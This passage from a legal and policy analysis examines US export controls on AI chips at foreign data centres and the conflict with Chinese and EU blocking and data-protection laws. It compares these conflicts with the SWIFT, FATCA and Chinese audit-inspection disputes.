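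A provider can ask the court to cancel an order for contents if complying would break foreign law. The CLOUD Act's procedure for this covers only customers who are neither US persons nor US residents, and only the laws of countries that have a special data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. In other cases a provider can still ask the court to weigh the foreign law, but is much less certain to succeed.

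Suppose a tenant in Johor can rent the same chips from Amazon or from a Malaysian company. If US prosecutors suspect that the tenant is training a model for a Chinese weapons laboratory, they can get a warrant and serve it on Amazon, but they can't enforce it against a Malaysian company with no American business. They would have to use the legal-assistance treaty in force between the two countries since 2009, and Malaysian authorities would decide whether to help. A US court may have jurisdiction over a foreign company with an American office or substantial American business, but most small operators have neither.

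When an American company runs the chips, the US government can compel disclosure, but it usually has to satisfy a court before it gets detailed records or files. When a foreign company runs them, the government has little power to compel anything and relies on the company's need for chips. Under the remote-access rule, for example, an operator that won't answer a seller's questions may lose the sale, and no judge reviews those questions first. Tenants who chose a Malaysian operator to stay out of reach of US law may therefore have less procedural protection against US demands than Amazon's tenants.

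Some customers do choose operators for that reason. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told the French Senate he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French public data to American authorities without French approval. European governments and companies have cited this risk as a reason to buy local cloud services. A Chinese tenant with something to hide has an even stronger reason to avoid American operators. US legal powers may therefore be greatest over the data centres where BIS expects the least trouble.

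### Cloud firms as regulators

A government that can't inspect every workload might ask cloud firms to do some of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes this and, as quoted by Rahman and Tajdari, describes computing providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". A few large firms supply much of the world's rented AI computing, already know who pays them, and can suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

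BIS had proposed a version of this in January 2024. The proposal would have required American cloud firms to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. It was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind its AI reporting provisions. The November 2026 rule takes up the customer checks and extends them to foreign operators through their suppliers, but it focuses more on who the customers are than on what they train.

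Tenants can object that such duties turn a supplier into an informant. Banks show how this might develop. They must report suspicious transactions, generally without telling the customer, and face penalties for missing one but rarely for reporting too many. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of jobs that involved no training, so an operator that used it on 10,000 such jobs would have about 300 jobs from innocent tenants to investigate or report.

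Cloud firms also have a conflict of interest that banks mostly lack. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, and some of their cloud customers are competitors. A duty to examine those customers' training jobs would give the firms a lawful reason to look at commercially valuable information about their competitors. The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids authorities to impose a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what their customers store, but an EU government could still order a company to produce information about a particular suspect.

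Defenders of the proposal can answer that a government that gets no help from operators may demand access for its own inspectors, which may be worse. They can also limit the duty to keeping billing records and answering lawful orders, so that no operator has to open a file. That would be a reasonable compromise for tenants, but it would miss a tenant that splits its training among several operators. Rahman and Tajdari note that detecting such a tenant depends on every operator reliably classifying its own share of the work. Somebody would also have to combine the operators' records, and would then know more about the tenant's business than any single operator does.

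## Laws that forbid companies to comply with foreign tracking rules

Some governments use blocking laws to forbid companies to cooperate with demands like those BIS makes. These laws are of two types. A disclosure ban forbids a company to give certain data to a foreign authority, so a Shanghai data centre could break one by sending BIS a list of its chips. A compliance ban forbids a company to obey a particular foreign rule, even if no data is involved. The same data centre could break this type of ban by turning away a customer because the EAR require it.

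The United States has its own blocking law, the antiboycott rules that Congress passed in the 1970s in response to the Arab League's boycott of Israel. BIS enforces these rules, which forbid American companies to join foreign boycotts that the US government does not support, or to answer certain questions about their business with the boycotted country. This makes it hard for Washington to object to blocking laws in principle, though it can still object to a particular Chinese or European one.

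### Bans on giving data to foreign authorities

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies "without the approval of the competent authorities". Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (2021) applies the same rule to personal information. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so the rule covers even data that is not sensitive, such as a list of serial numbers. BIS probably counts as a law-enforcement body, because it has agents who investigate crimes and the Chinese term for such bodies also covers agencies that enforce administrative rules.

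Neither article names the authority a company should ask or sets a deadline for its answer. A request about chips would probably involve the Ministry of Commerce, which has required its permission for foreign export-control investigations since 2007.

Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign court judgment or agency decision that demands personal data can be "recognised or enforceable in any manner" only if a treaty or similar agreement between governments supports it. Without one, the order has no legal force in the EU, but the article does not forbid a company to answer it and leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad.

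According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), such an order provides neither the legal basis nor the transfer ground that the GDPR requires. The guidelines cover official requests from any public authority, whether or not refusal carries a penalty, so they apply to a non-binding letter from BIS as well as to a subpoena. An operator that holds the data for a customer must tell the customer about the request and should follow the customer's instructions.

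A company might argue that it had to disclose data to avoid American penalties. The EDPB accepts that a company's legitimate interests could justify a disclosure in exceptional circumstances. But in a law-enforcement setting, it has taken the view that a person's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding such penalties.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act covers non-personal data that cloud firms and similar providers hold in the EU. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires them to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. If answering a foreign order would risk such a conflict and no treaty covers it, the provider may hand over the data only on three conditions:

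- The foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to give reasons and show that it is proportionate.
- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take into account the interests that EU or national law protects.

A BIS subpoena about one suspected shipment could meet these conditions, since BIS needs a court to enforce it against an unwilling company. A licence condition requiring monthly location reports for every chip would probably not meet them, because it is not aimed at any suspect and actions under the 2018 export-control act are largely exempt from ordinary court review.

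The provider can ask a national authority whether the conditions are met, and may refuse the request if it gets no reply within a month. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, helps providers obtain these opinions, according to its page *International governmental access to data*. The rules do not affect transfers to private companies, according to the same page. An operator can therefore send its chip records to Nvidia without triggering Article 32, even if Nvidia later gives them to BIS.

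The GDPR has a similar gap. If BIS asks an American parent company for data and the parent asks its German subsidiary, the EDPB considers the parent's request outside Article 48. The subsidiary must still follow the GDPR's ordinary rules on transfers.

| Disclosure ban | Highest penalty | How to get permission | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | 5 million yuan and loss of the business licence | Approval from the Chinese authorities | Companies cite it against foreign demands; published penalties are hard to find |
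| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover | The same | Much the same |
| GDPR, Article 48 | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No general procedure; the company must find its own legal basis and transfer ground | No prominent fine for answering a foreign authority |
| Data Act, Article 32 | Each member state decides | An opinion from a national authority | In application since September 2025, with no prominent case |

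European regulators punish unlawful data transfers. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. But that case concerned routine transfers, not transfers ordered by a US agency.

### Bans on obeying the foreign rule

China has introduced its compliance bans in stages. The Ministry of Commerce issued the first general blocking rules in January 2021. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, they target foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese parties' normal business with companies in third countries. If the ministry finds such a measure, it can order that the measure be "not accepted, executed, or observed". A Chinese company that disobeys the order risks a warning or a fine, and may have to compensate a Chinese party it harmed. A company can apply for an exemption from the order, and the ministry should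 normally decide within 30 days.

China's commerce ministry did not use its Blocking Rules for five years, according to Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026). On 2 May 2026 it issued its first order under them, forbidding compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also binds foreign companies' subsidiaries in China, whatever their global policies require.

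The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further in that it does not depend on a prior order. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to implement "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue. The law has no exemption procedure like the one in the ministry's rules. A regulation of March 2025 spelled out the government's powers to seize assets and restrict dealings, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on implementing anti-foreign sanctions law* (2025). China's Supreme People's Court published its first decision on private suits at about the same time, as Jones Day's *China Boosts Enforcement of Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2025) reports.

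China has also punished a few foreign companies by putting them on its Unreliable Entity List. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. The listing barred Chinese companies from giving data to TechInsights.

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, added Decree 835, on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* translates it in full. The Ministry of Justice leads the assessment of a foreign measure, which considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens. Once the ministry has condemned a measure, "No organization or individual may execute or assist in executing such measures."

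The test of an appropriate connection resembles the European Community's argument against American controls in 1982. But Decree 835 gives officials much stronger tools than a protest. They can inspect a suspected company's premises and copy its records. They can put a foreign company that helped carry out the measure on a list, freeze its Chinese assets and forbid anyone in China to give it data. Reed Smith says these sanctions can extend to companies the listed company controls. A company that violates a specific prohibition order can also lose its right to trade across China's borders.

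### Nuctech and the first use of Decree 835

Decree 835 was first used a month after it took effect, in a dispute over data held by Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, European Commission officials inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch offices to look for unfair foreign subsidies and asked for employees' emails, which were on servers in China. China Daily (2026) reports that Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law, and that two EU courts declined to suspend the investigation.

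On 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border investigation improper. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objected to how much information the EU wanted from inside China and called much of it irrelevant. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, concludes that Nuctech's European companies must now break either EU law or Chinese law. Under EU law, another state's ban on complying does not excuse a company.

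Beijing would see a BIS demand for records from Shanghai much as it saw the Commission's, and BIS's demand might have a weaker basis. The Commission was investigating companies that were incorporated and did business in the EU, whereas BIS's claim over a Shanghai data centre may rest only on the chips.

### Could China block the chip rules?

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its remote-access rule, China's foreign ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and, in the statement quoted by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), complained of interference in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. That complaint is close to the condition that triggers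 China's 2021 blocking rules, but China does not appear to have issued an order against the chip rule so far.

Suppose the ministry did issue an order, and a Malaysian operator then ended a Chinese company's rental to comply with the EAR. The 2021 rules would bind the operator's Chinese subsidiary but not the operator itself. But according to Debevoise, an order gives Chinese parties a basis for suing foreign companies. The former tenant could therefore claim damages in a Chinese court and collect them from the operator's assets in China. An operator with no assets or customers there would face little risk.

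Beijing has reasons not to issue an order. Doing so would not give the tenant its chips back, and it could make American suppliers less willing to deal with any company that has Chinese operations. Chinese companies that buy American chips under licence also need to answer BIS's questions. The government can keep more control by deciding case by case which answers to allow, as it did with end-use visits.

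### The European list

The EU Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids EU companies and residents to comply "actively or by deliberate omission, with any requirement or prohibition" based on the foreign laws listed in its annex. The EU wrote it in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated the annex in 2018 when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The annex does not include the EAR's chip controls or the 2018 act that authorizes them.

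A cloud firm's Frankfurt subsidiary can therefore obey the chip controls without breaking the Blocking Statute, but it also cannot cite the statute to BIS as a reason for refusing. The Commission could add the chip controls to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. It has little incentive to do so, because European governments themselves restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

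The statute's record also suggests that a listing would not help much. Each member state sets its own penalties, and in Germany the maximum fine is €500,000. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against the bank BAWAG, which had closed Cuban customers' accounts ahead of its sale to an American investor. Austria dropped the case after BAWAG reopened the accounts. Companies can ask the Commission for permission to obey a listed law if refusing would seriously damage their interests or the EU's. Clearstream, a firm in the Deutsche Börse group that holds securities for banks, got such permission in 2020 for US sanctions on Iran, and the EU's General Court upheld it in 2023.

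Private parties can also rely on the statute. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose group earned about half its turnover in the United States, ended its contracts with Iran's Bank Melli. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the ban applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to act. If the evidence suggested that Telekom was obeying US sanctions, Telekom had to prove that it ended the contracts for another reason. But the court also told German judges to weigh the bank's claim against the losses Telekom might suffer in the United States, so a European company that breaks the statute can still argue against having to restore the contract.

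### One demand in Shanghai and Frankfurt

Suppose a Singaporean cloud firm has subsidiaries in Shanghai and Frankfurt, both of which own lawfully bought AI chips. Each subsidiary keeps a daily log of every chip's serial number, rack and location-check result, along with the name of the technician on duty. BIS writes to both subsidiaries asking for a year of logs.

| What the firm might disclose | Shanghai | Frankfurt |
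|---|---|---|
| Logs without names, sent to BIS | Needs Chinese approval | Allowed, unless it would break another law or a contract |
| Logs with technicians' names, sent to BIS | Needs Chinese approval | Barred, unless the firm finds a legal basis and a transfer ground |
| Logs without names, sent to an American supplier that will pass them to BIS | Probably needs Chinese approval | Allowed, unless a contract forbids it |
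| A signed statement to BIS that every chip is in place | Probably needs Chinese approval | Allowed |
| Copies without names that the parent already holds in Singapore | Outside Article 36's wording if the copies left China lawfully | Allowed |
| Any of these, after China condemns the US demand under Decree 835 | Barred without an exemption | EU law does not change, but the firm risks penalties in China |

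The Frankfurt subsidiary can solve most of its problem by deleting the technicians' names from the logs, since BIS does not need them to find out whether a chip has moved. The remaining data is non-personal, and the Data Act restricts its disclosure only if some other law protects it, for instance because the logs reveal a tenant's trade secrets.

The subsidiary could still breach Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, which forbids German residents to issue a declaration that they are taking part in a boycott of another state. A record of chip locations is not such a declaration, but a signed promise to BIS never to serve Chinese customers comes much closer to being one. The subsidiary should therefore limit any promise to what the licence requires.

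Deleting the names does not help in Shanghai, because Article 36 covers all data. Sending the logs through a supplier is also risky. The article does not mention private recipients, but Chinese officials could fairly regard a supplier that collects logs for BIS as a way around the ban. They could also treat the signed statement as data, since it summarises the logs. China's Export Control Law also forbids anyone in China to send export-control information abroad if it endangers national security.

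A company's legal position can depend on where it stores its records, because Article 36 applies to data "stored" in China. If the Shanghai subsidiary sent its logs to the parent every night for ordinary maintenance, before BIS asked for anything, the parent could argue that in handing over the copies in Singapore it is disclosing Singaporean records. That argument depends on China's rules for data exports, which are strictest for data that the government classifies as important. It also would not protect the parent if China condemned the US demand, because Decree 835 applies wherever the data is.

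Debevoise considers it unclear what Decree 835 requires of companies outside China. The ban covers every organisation and individual, but the translated text lets only "a Chinese citizen or organization" apply for permission to comply. The Shanghai subsidiary can presumably apply because it is incorporated in China, but the Frankfurt subsidiary and the parent may not be able to. Caixin Global (2026) lists separating the businesses as another response to such conflicts. Here, the firm could keep the Shanghai logs and staff apart from the rest of the group, so that nobody outside China could answer tracking requests about the Shanghai subsidiary.

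### How American courts treat a trapped company

If BIS or a prosecutor asks a US court to enforce the demand, the Shanghai subsidiary can argue that Chinese law prevents it from complying. The leading case is *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss holding company sued to recover assets worth more than $100 million that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The government suspected that the company was a front for the German chemical group I.G. Farben, and asked for a Swiss bank's records. Swiss authorities stopped the company from handing them over, but it did produce more than 190,000 other documents.

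The trial court dismissed the company's claim as punishment for not producing the records. The Supreme Court reversed because the company had acted in good faith and could not comply. But it did not treat Swiss law as a reason to cancel the order, and it allowed the trial judge to draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. An operator that cannot produce its logs may therefore still lose its case, even if the court does not punish it for the failure.

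*Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987) deals with whether to make the order at all. Two people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued the French manufacturers and asked for their documents. The manufacturers cited a French law of 1980 that made it a crime to supply evidence for foreign proceedings outside the treaty channels. The Supreme Court held that the French law did not deprive an American court of the power to order disclosure. Judges should instead weigh five factors:

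- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm American interests, or disclosure the interests of the country where the information is.

Most of these factors count against the company in the case of the Shanghai logs. The logs are central to finding a missing chip, and American judges give national security great weight. The company's best arguments are that the logs originated in China and that BIS could ask for a visit instead. If BIS wants every log for a year without suspecting any particular chip, the company can also argue that the demand is too broad.

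Lower American courts also consider how likely the company is to suffer for obeying them, and weak enforcement of a blocking law matters most here. French courts convicted a lawyer under the 1980 law in a case that ended in 2007, and fined him €10,000. Because there have been so few prosecutions, companies have rarely persuaded American judges that France would punish them.

Chinese companies have had the same difficulty. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the two countries' legal-assistance agreement. The courts found that China seldom provided such records and was unlikely to punish the banks severely.

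Fortune (2026) reports that Beijing condemned US sanctions for years while quietly letting its largest companies comply, to protect their access to the American financial system. This had weakened Chinese companies' position, because they could usually comply without expecting a penalty at home. The orders of May 2026 give the next Chinese company better evidence that the risk of a penalty is real, though two cases do not establish a pattern. The orders also make it harder for companies to plan, since Beijing can use an occasionally enforced law against whichever company it wants to pressure.

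The defence of foreign compulsion applies when a company has already broken US law because another country required it to. Under the current edition of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, courts may excuse the violation or reduce the penalty only if the company tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and appears likely to suffer severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law. In 2021, after 16 years of litigation, a federal appeals court threw out a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C makers on a closely related ground, because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices.

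The defence that foreign law compelled the conduct is harder to use in export cases. In 2001 a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected it in a prosecution over sales to Cuba through Canada and Britain. Both countries had laws against obeying the US embargo, but the judge reasoned that neither required anyone to sell to Cuba. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese blocking order. The order might forbid an operator to refuse a Chinese tenant because of the EAR, but it would not require the operator to have chips to rent.

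### When BIS can simply refuse

All three doctrines limit what a court does to a company. They help the company when BIS needs a judge to enforce a subpoena or when the government wants to punish a violation. They do little when the company asks BIS for a licence, because BIS can refuse without going to a judge or proving that the company did anything wrong.

The Shanghai subsidiary could tell BIS that it would send the logs if Chinese law allowed it. Under *Rogers*, that good faith might save it from a court's penalty. BIS could believe the subsidiary and still refuse to license more chips because it cannot check where the last ones went. The risk that chips are missing is the same whatever the reason for withholding the logs. A court would be unlikely to overturn that decision because the 2018 act allows so little review.

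The 2019 bank cases show how the two kinds of pressure differ. Two of the banks had branches in the United States, so a court could fine them for contempt. The third had no American branch and received a different type of subpoena, linked to its accounts with American banks. If it kept refusing to comply, the government could order those banks to close its accounts, which would probably be worse than the fines for a bank that deals in dollars.

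A company might have a better argument if it had already received a licence. Suppose BIS licensed chips for Shanghai on condition that the subsidiary send its logs every month, and China later banned the transfers. If BIS then tried to fine the subsidiary, the subsidiary could plead foreign compulsion. The plea would be weak if Chinese law had required approval from the start and the subsidiary had never applied. Even if the subsidiary avoided the fine, BIS could still revoke the licence or refuse the next one.

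The missing Shanghai logs can also harm the rest of the group. The Singaporean parent needs BIS licences for new chips at its own sites, and BIS could count the missing logs against its applications. No law in Singapore or Germany would have stopped the parent or the Frankfurt subsidiary from answering BIS about their own chips.

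## How earlier disputes over cross-border monitoring were settled

A company caught between BIS rules and Chinese law can't end the conflict itself, because neither government has to accept the other's law as an excuse for breaking its own. To end it, the governments can agree on who may ask for which information and who hands it over. The United States has reached such agreements in disputes over payment records, foreign bank accounts and company audits.

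### Payment records from SWIFT

SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based near Brussels, carries banks' messages to each other about international payments. A message typically names the payer, the recipient, their banks and the amount. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury wanted to use these messages to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a copy of its European records in Virginia, so the Treasury served subpoenas there without asking a judge or a European government. It had issued 64 by 2006. SWIFT could not search the contents of its messages for one suspect, so it handed over large batches for the Treasury to search. SWIFT got the Treasury to limit its searches to terrorism, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them.

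The programme was secret until The New York Times revealed it in June 2006. Three months later, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data-protection law. SWIFT said it was only a processor acting for its member banks, but the commission treated it as a controller, largely because SWIFT had decided on its own to answer the subpoenas and negotiated the terms. Refusing the Treasury, however, would have exposed SWIFT to American penalties. Some European lawmakers also called the transfers "disproportionate" and objected that the United States offered nothing similar in return, according to EPIC's *European Parliament Rejects Data Disclosure Deal* (2010).

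The Treasury kept issuing subpoenas. In 2007 it promised the EU in writing to use the data only against terrorism, and in 2008 the Belgian commission closed its case without a penalty. But SWIFT had meanwhile decided to reorganise its computers. It moved the copy of its database from the United States to Europe (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *European Parliament Rejects the SWIFT Agreement*), and the new system started on 1 January 2010 (European Commission, 2010). American subpoenas could then no longer easily reach messages between European banks, so the Treasury needed the EU's help.

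EU governments approved an interim SWIFT agreement with the United States on 30 November 2009. The Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Parliament a say in such agreements, took effect the next day, as the Parliament's Green group, Greens/EFA, pointed out. The Parliament rejected the agreement on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA* reproduces the Parliament's statement that the vote made the text legally void. DW's *No to SWIFT deal* (2010) reports that members of the Parliament had resisted American appeals to keep the deal, which would have lasted only nine months.

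The two sides signed a new agreement on 28 June, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. It works in four steps:

- The Treasury sends SWIFT a request for data and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
- Europol checks that the request identifies the data, explains why the Treasury needs it and is as narrow as possible.
- If Europol approves, the request is binding in the EU as well as in the United States, and SWIFT must send the data.
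- The Treasury may search the data only if it already has reason to link the person to terrorism. Independent overseers, including an EU appointee, can question a search or block it.

SWIFT can answer an American request without breaking EU law because a treaty gives the request legal force in Europe. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, which came later, foreign orders also need a treaty to have legal force there.

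Europol's check has been weaker in practice than on paper. In 2011 Europol's own data-protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague to assess, and that Europol had relied partly on what American officials told it orally. Europol also receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to approve requests. In 2013 the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension after press reports that American intelligence had also tapped SWIFT directly. The Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement. The main complaint remains that the Treasury receives data about many people whom nobody suspects. The agreement provides for regular joint reviews, and the fifth covered the period up to November 2018, according to Parltrack.

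### American customers of foreign banks

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law against hiding money abroad, requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. A bank that refuses generally faces a 30 per cent tax on the payments it receives from US securities, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Of Justice To Examine GDPR Compliance Of FATCA-Related Bank Data*.

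Many foreign banks could not lawfully comply. Bank-secrecy laws and EU data-protection law restricted what they could tell the IRS, and Swiss criminal law forbids performing official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. Congress had foreseen part of this problem and required a bank to ask the customer for a waiver if local law blocked a report, and to close the account if the customer refused.

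The United States signed its first agreements under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) before the law's withholding tax took effect. The IRS postponed the start of the tax from January 2013 to July 2014, while banks pressed their own governments for relief and some turned American customers away. In February 2012, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain announced with the United States that they would work on a way to pass account information between governments. Britain signed the first agreement that September, and more than 100 countries and territories followed.

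Under the most common version, Model 1, the host country passes its own law requiring banks to find and report American customers. The banks report to their national tax authority, which sends the information to the IRS. A bank in Brussels therefore obeys Belgian law and deals with Belgian officials. In return, the United States stops threatening it with the 30 per cent tax. The United States also promised to send some information about foreigners' accounts in American banks, though less than it receives.

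Switzerland chose Model 2, under which banks report directly to the IRS with their government's permission. If a customer doesn't consent, the bank reports only totals, without names, and the IRS has to ask the Swiss tax authority for the details.

These agreements removed the objection that a foreign agency was giving orders to local banks, but they did not settle whether the host government may send its residents' data abroad. "Accidental Americans", who were born in the United States but have no other ties to it, have challenged such transfers in Belgium. In May 2023 the Belgian data-protection authority declared the transfers of their data unlawful and prohibited them. Belgium's finance ministry appealed, and in December the Market Court in Brussels annulled the decision. Slaughter and May's *International transfers in the limelight again with Belgian decision on FATCA* explains that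 the authority had not given sufficient reasons.

A chamber of the authority with different members reached the same result on 24 April 2025. It found that the transfers lacked a legal basis, that the ministry had not properly informed the people concerned, and that the United States did not send equivalent data back, according to Realtid's *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR*. This time it gave the ministry a year to comply. According to EY's *Belgium*, from 26 April 2026 the authority would prohibit transfers that still broke the rules.

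The ministry appealed again, and in late 2025 the Market Court referred 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025) summarises them. The most important questions are about Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps older international agreements in force if they complied with the EU law that applied before 24 May 2016. Belgium signed its FATCA agreement in 2014 and relies on this article. The Market Court asked who has to prove that an agreement complied with the older law, and whether the GDPR can protect such an agreement indefinitely.

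The authority's deadline passed before the Court of Justice had answered. In early 2026 the campaigners offered an online tool for asking the finance ministry to erase a person's data, but people had sent only 27 letters with it when The Brussels Times' *Sharing tax records with US* reported on it. Some governments want to change the law. Spain proposed in April 2026 to loosen the GDPR's exceptions for transfers abroad, and in September it proposed a new rule, which names FATCA, on repeated transfers between tax authorities, according to Realtid. Pinner (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* that on 26 October the leader of an accidental Americans' group asked the European Data Protection Board to confirm that its limits on large, systematic transfers still apply to tax data.

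The Belgian case also shows why a host government might defend an agreement against its own data-protection authority. According to Mondaq, if the Court of Justice rules against the transfers, the agreements might lose their effect, and European banks would again have to deal with the IRS directly. They would then face the 30 per cent tax with no lawful way to avoid it.

### Audit papers in China

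After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. An inspector reads the auditor's working papers, such as bank confirmations and notes of interviews, to see whether the auditor had good grounds for approving the accounts. By 2022 about 200 Chinese companies listed on American exchanges used auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong that the PCAOB could not inspect.

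Chinese rules required auditors to keep these papers in mainland China, and the state-secrets law made it risky to show them to foreigners. The 2020 version of the Securities Law also forbids foreign regulators from collecting evidence directly in China, and companies from sending securities records abroad without official approval.

American regulators tried for years to get Chinese audit papers by pressuring the auditors. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought proceedings against the Chinese members of five international accounting networks, including the Big Four, for withholding papers on companies it suspected of fraud. An SEC judge ordered a six-month ban for the Big Four's Chinese firms in 2014, but the SEC settled the next year for $500,000 from each. The penalties fell on the firms, although the refusal was mostly their government's decision. A 2013 memorandum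 on enforcement cooperation also failed to produce a final agreement, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022).

In April 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented much of its sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if Chinese authorities prevented full inspection of its auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB formally found on 16 December 2021 that it could not inspect the Chinese auditing firms, and from March 2022 the SEC published the names of companies at risk, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. In April 2022 China's securities regulator began to help the PCAOB get documents.

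The two countries signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB then tested it by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes what they obtained:

- They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and inspected eight audits. The choice included kinds of companies that China had treated as sensitive, such as large state-owned ones.
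- They read thousands of pages without redactions, and the Chinese authorities sent them the copies they asked for.
- They interviewed the auditors' staff and took testimony from witnesses whom China's securities regulator had arranged to appear.

The PCAOB withdrew its finding against China on 15 December 2022. Its inspectors later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which suggests they saw more than a prepared selection of good work.

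The American and Chinese accounts of the protocol differ. The PCAOB said that it chose its targets without consulting Chinese officials and had direct access to the auditors' staff. Yicai Global's *China, US Reach Audit Deal* reports that, according to the Chinese side, the two sides coordinate plans in advance and Chinese officials hand over the papers. Hogan Lovells adds that Chinese officials take part in interviews. Both accounts can be accurate. If American inspectors choose the files and Chinese officials deliver them, the PCAOB gets its evidence and China can say that no foreign regulator collected it alone.

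Suspicion returned in February 2026, when the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that new PCAOB members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). These inspections were in mainland China, whereas the first test had taken place in Hong Kong. The American side said it had not lowered its standards there and that continued full access was the key to cooperation, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

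### What pressure achieved

| | SWIFT | FATCA | Chinese audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Subpoenas for records in Virginia | 30 per cent tax on US payments | Removal from US exchanges |
| First agreement in force or signed | 2010, about nine years after the first subpoenas | 2012, two years after the law | 2022, 20 months after the delisting law |
| Who sends the information | SWIFT, once Europol approves | The host's tax authority, under Model 1 | Chinese regulators |
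| Main dispute since | Data about people nobody suspects | Whether the transfers comply with the GDPR | Whether access is really complete |

The Chinese case is the best evidence that a threat can change a government's mind. China had refused inspections for more than a decade but began cooperating within weeks of the SEC naming companies. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created (PCAOB (2022)). She had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports her claim. Beijing also had other reasons to settle, since its economy was weak and share prices of Chinese companies in New York had collapsed. FATCA is almost as clear an example, because European governments opened talks long before the tax was due.

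In the SWIFT case, by contrast, the pressure that produced the final agreement was mostly European. The United States had used pressure to get the data for eight years without an agreement, so it had little reason to negotiate. It accepted Europol's check and an EU-appointed overseer after SWIFT moved the records and the European Parliament voted down the easier deal.

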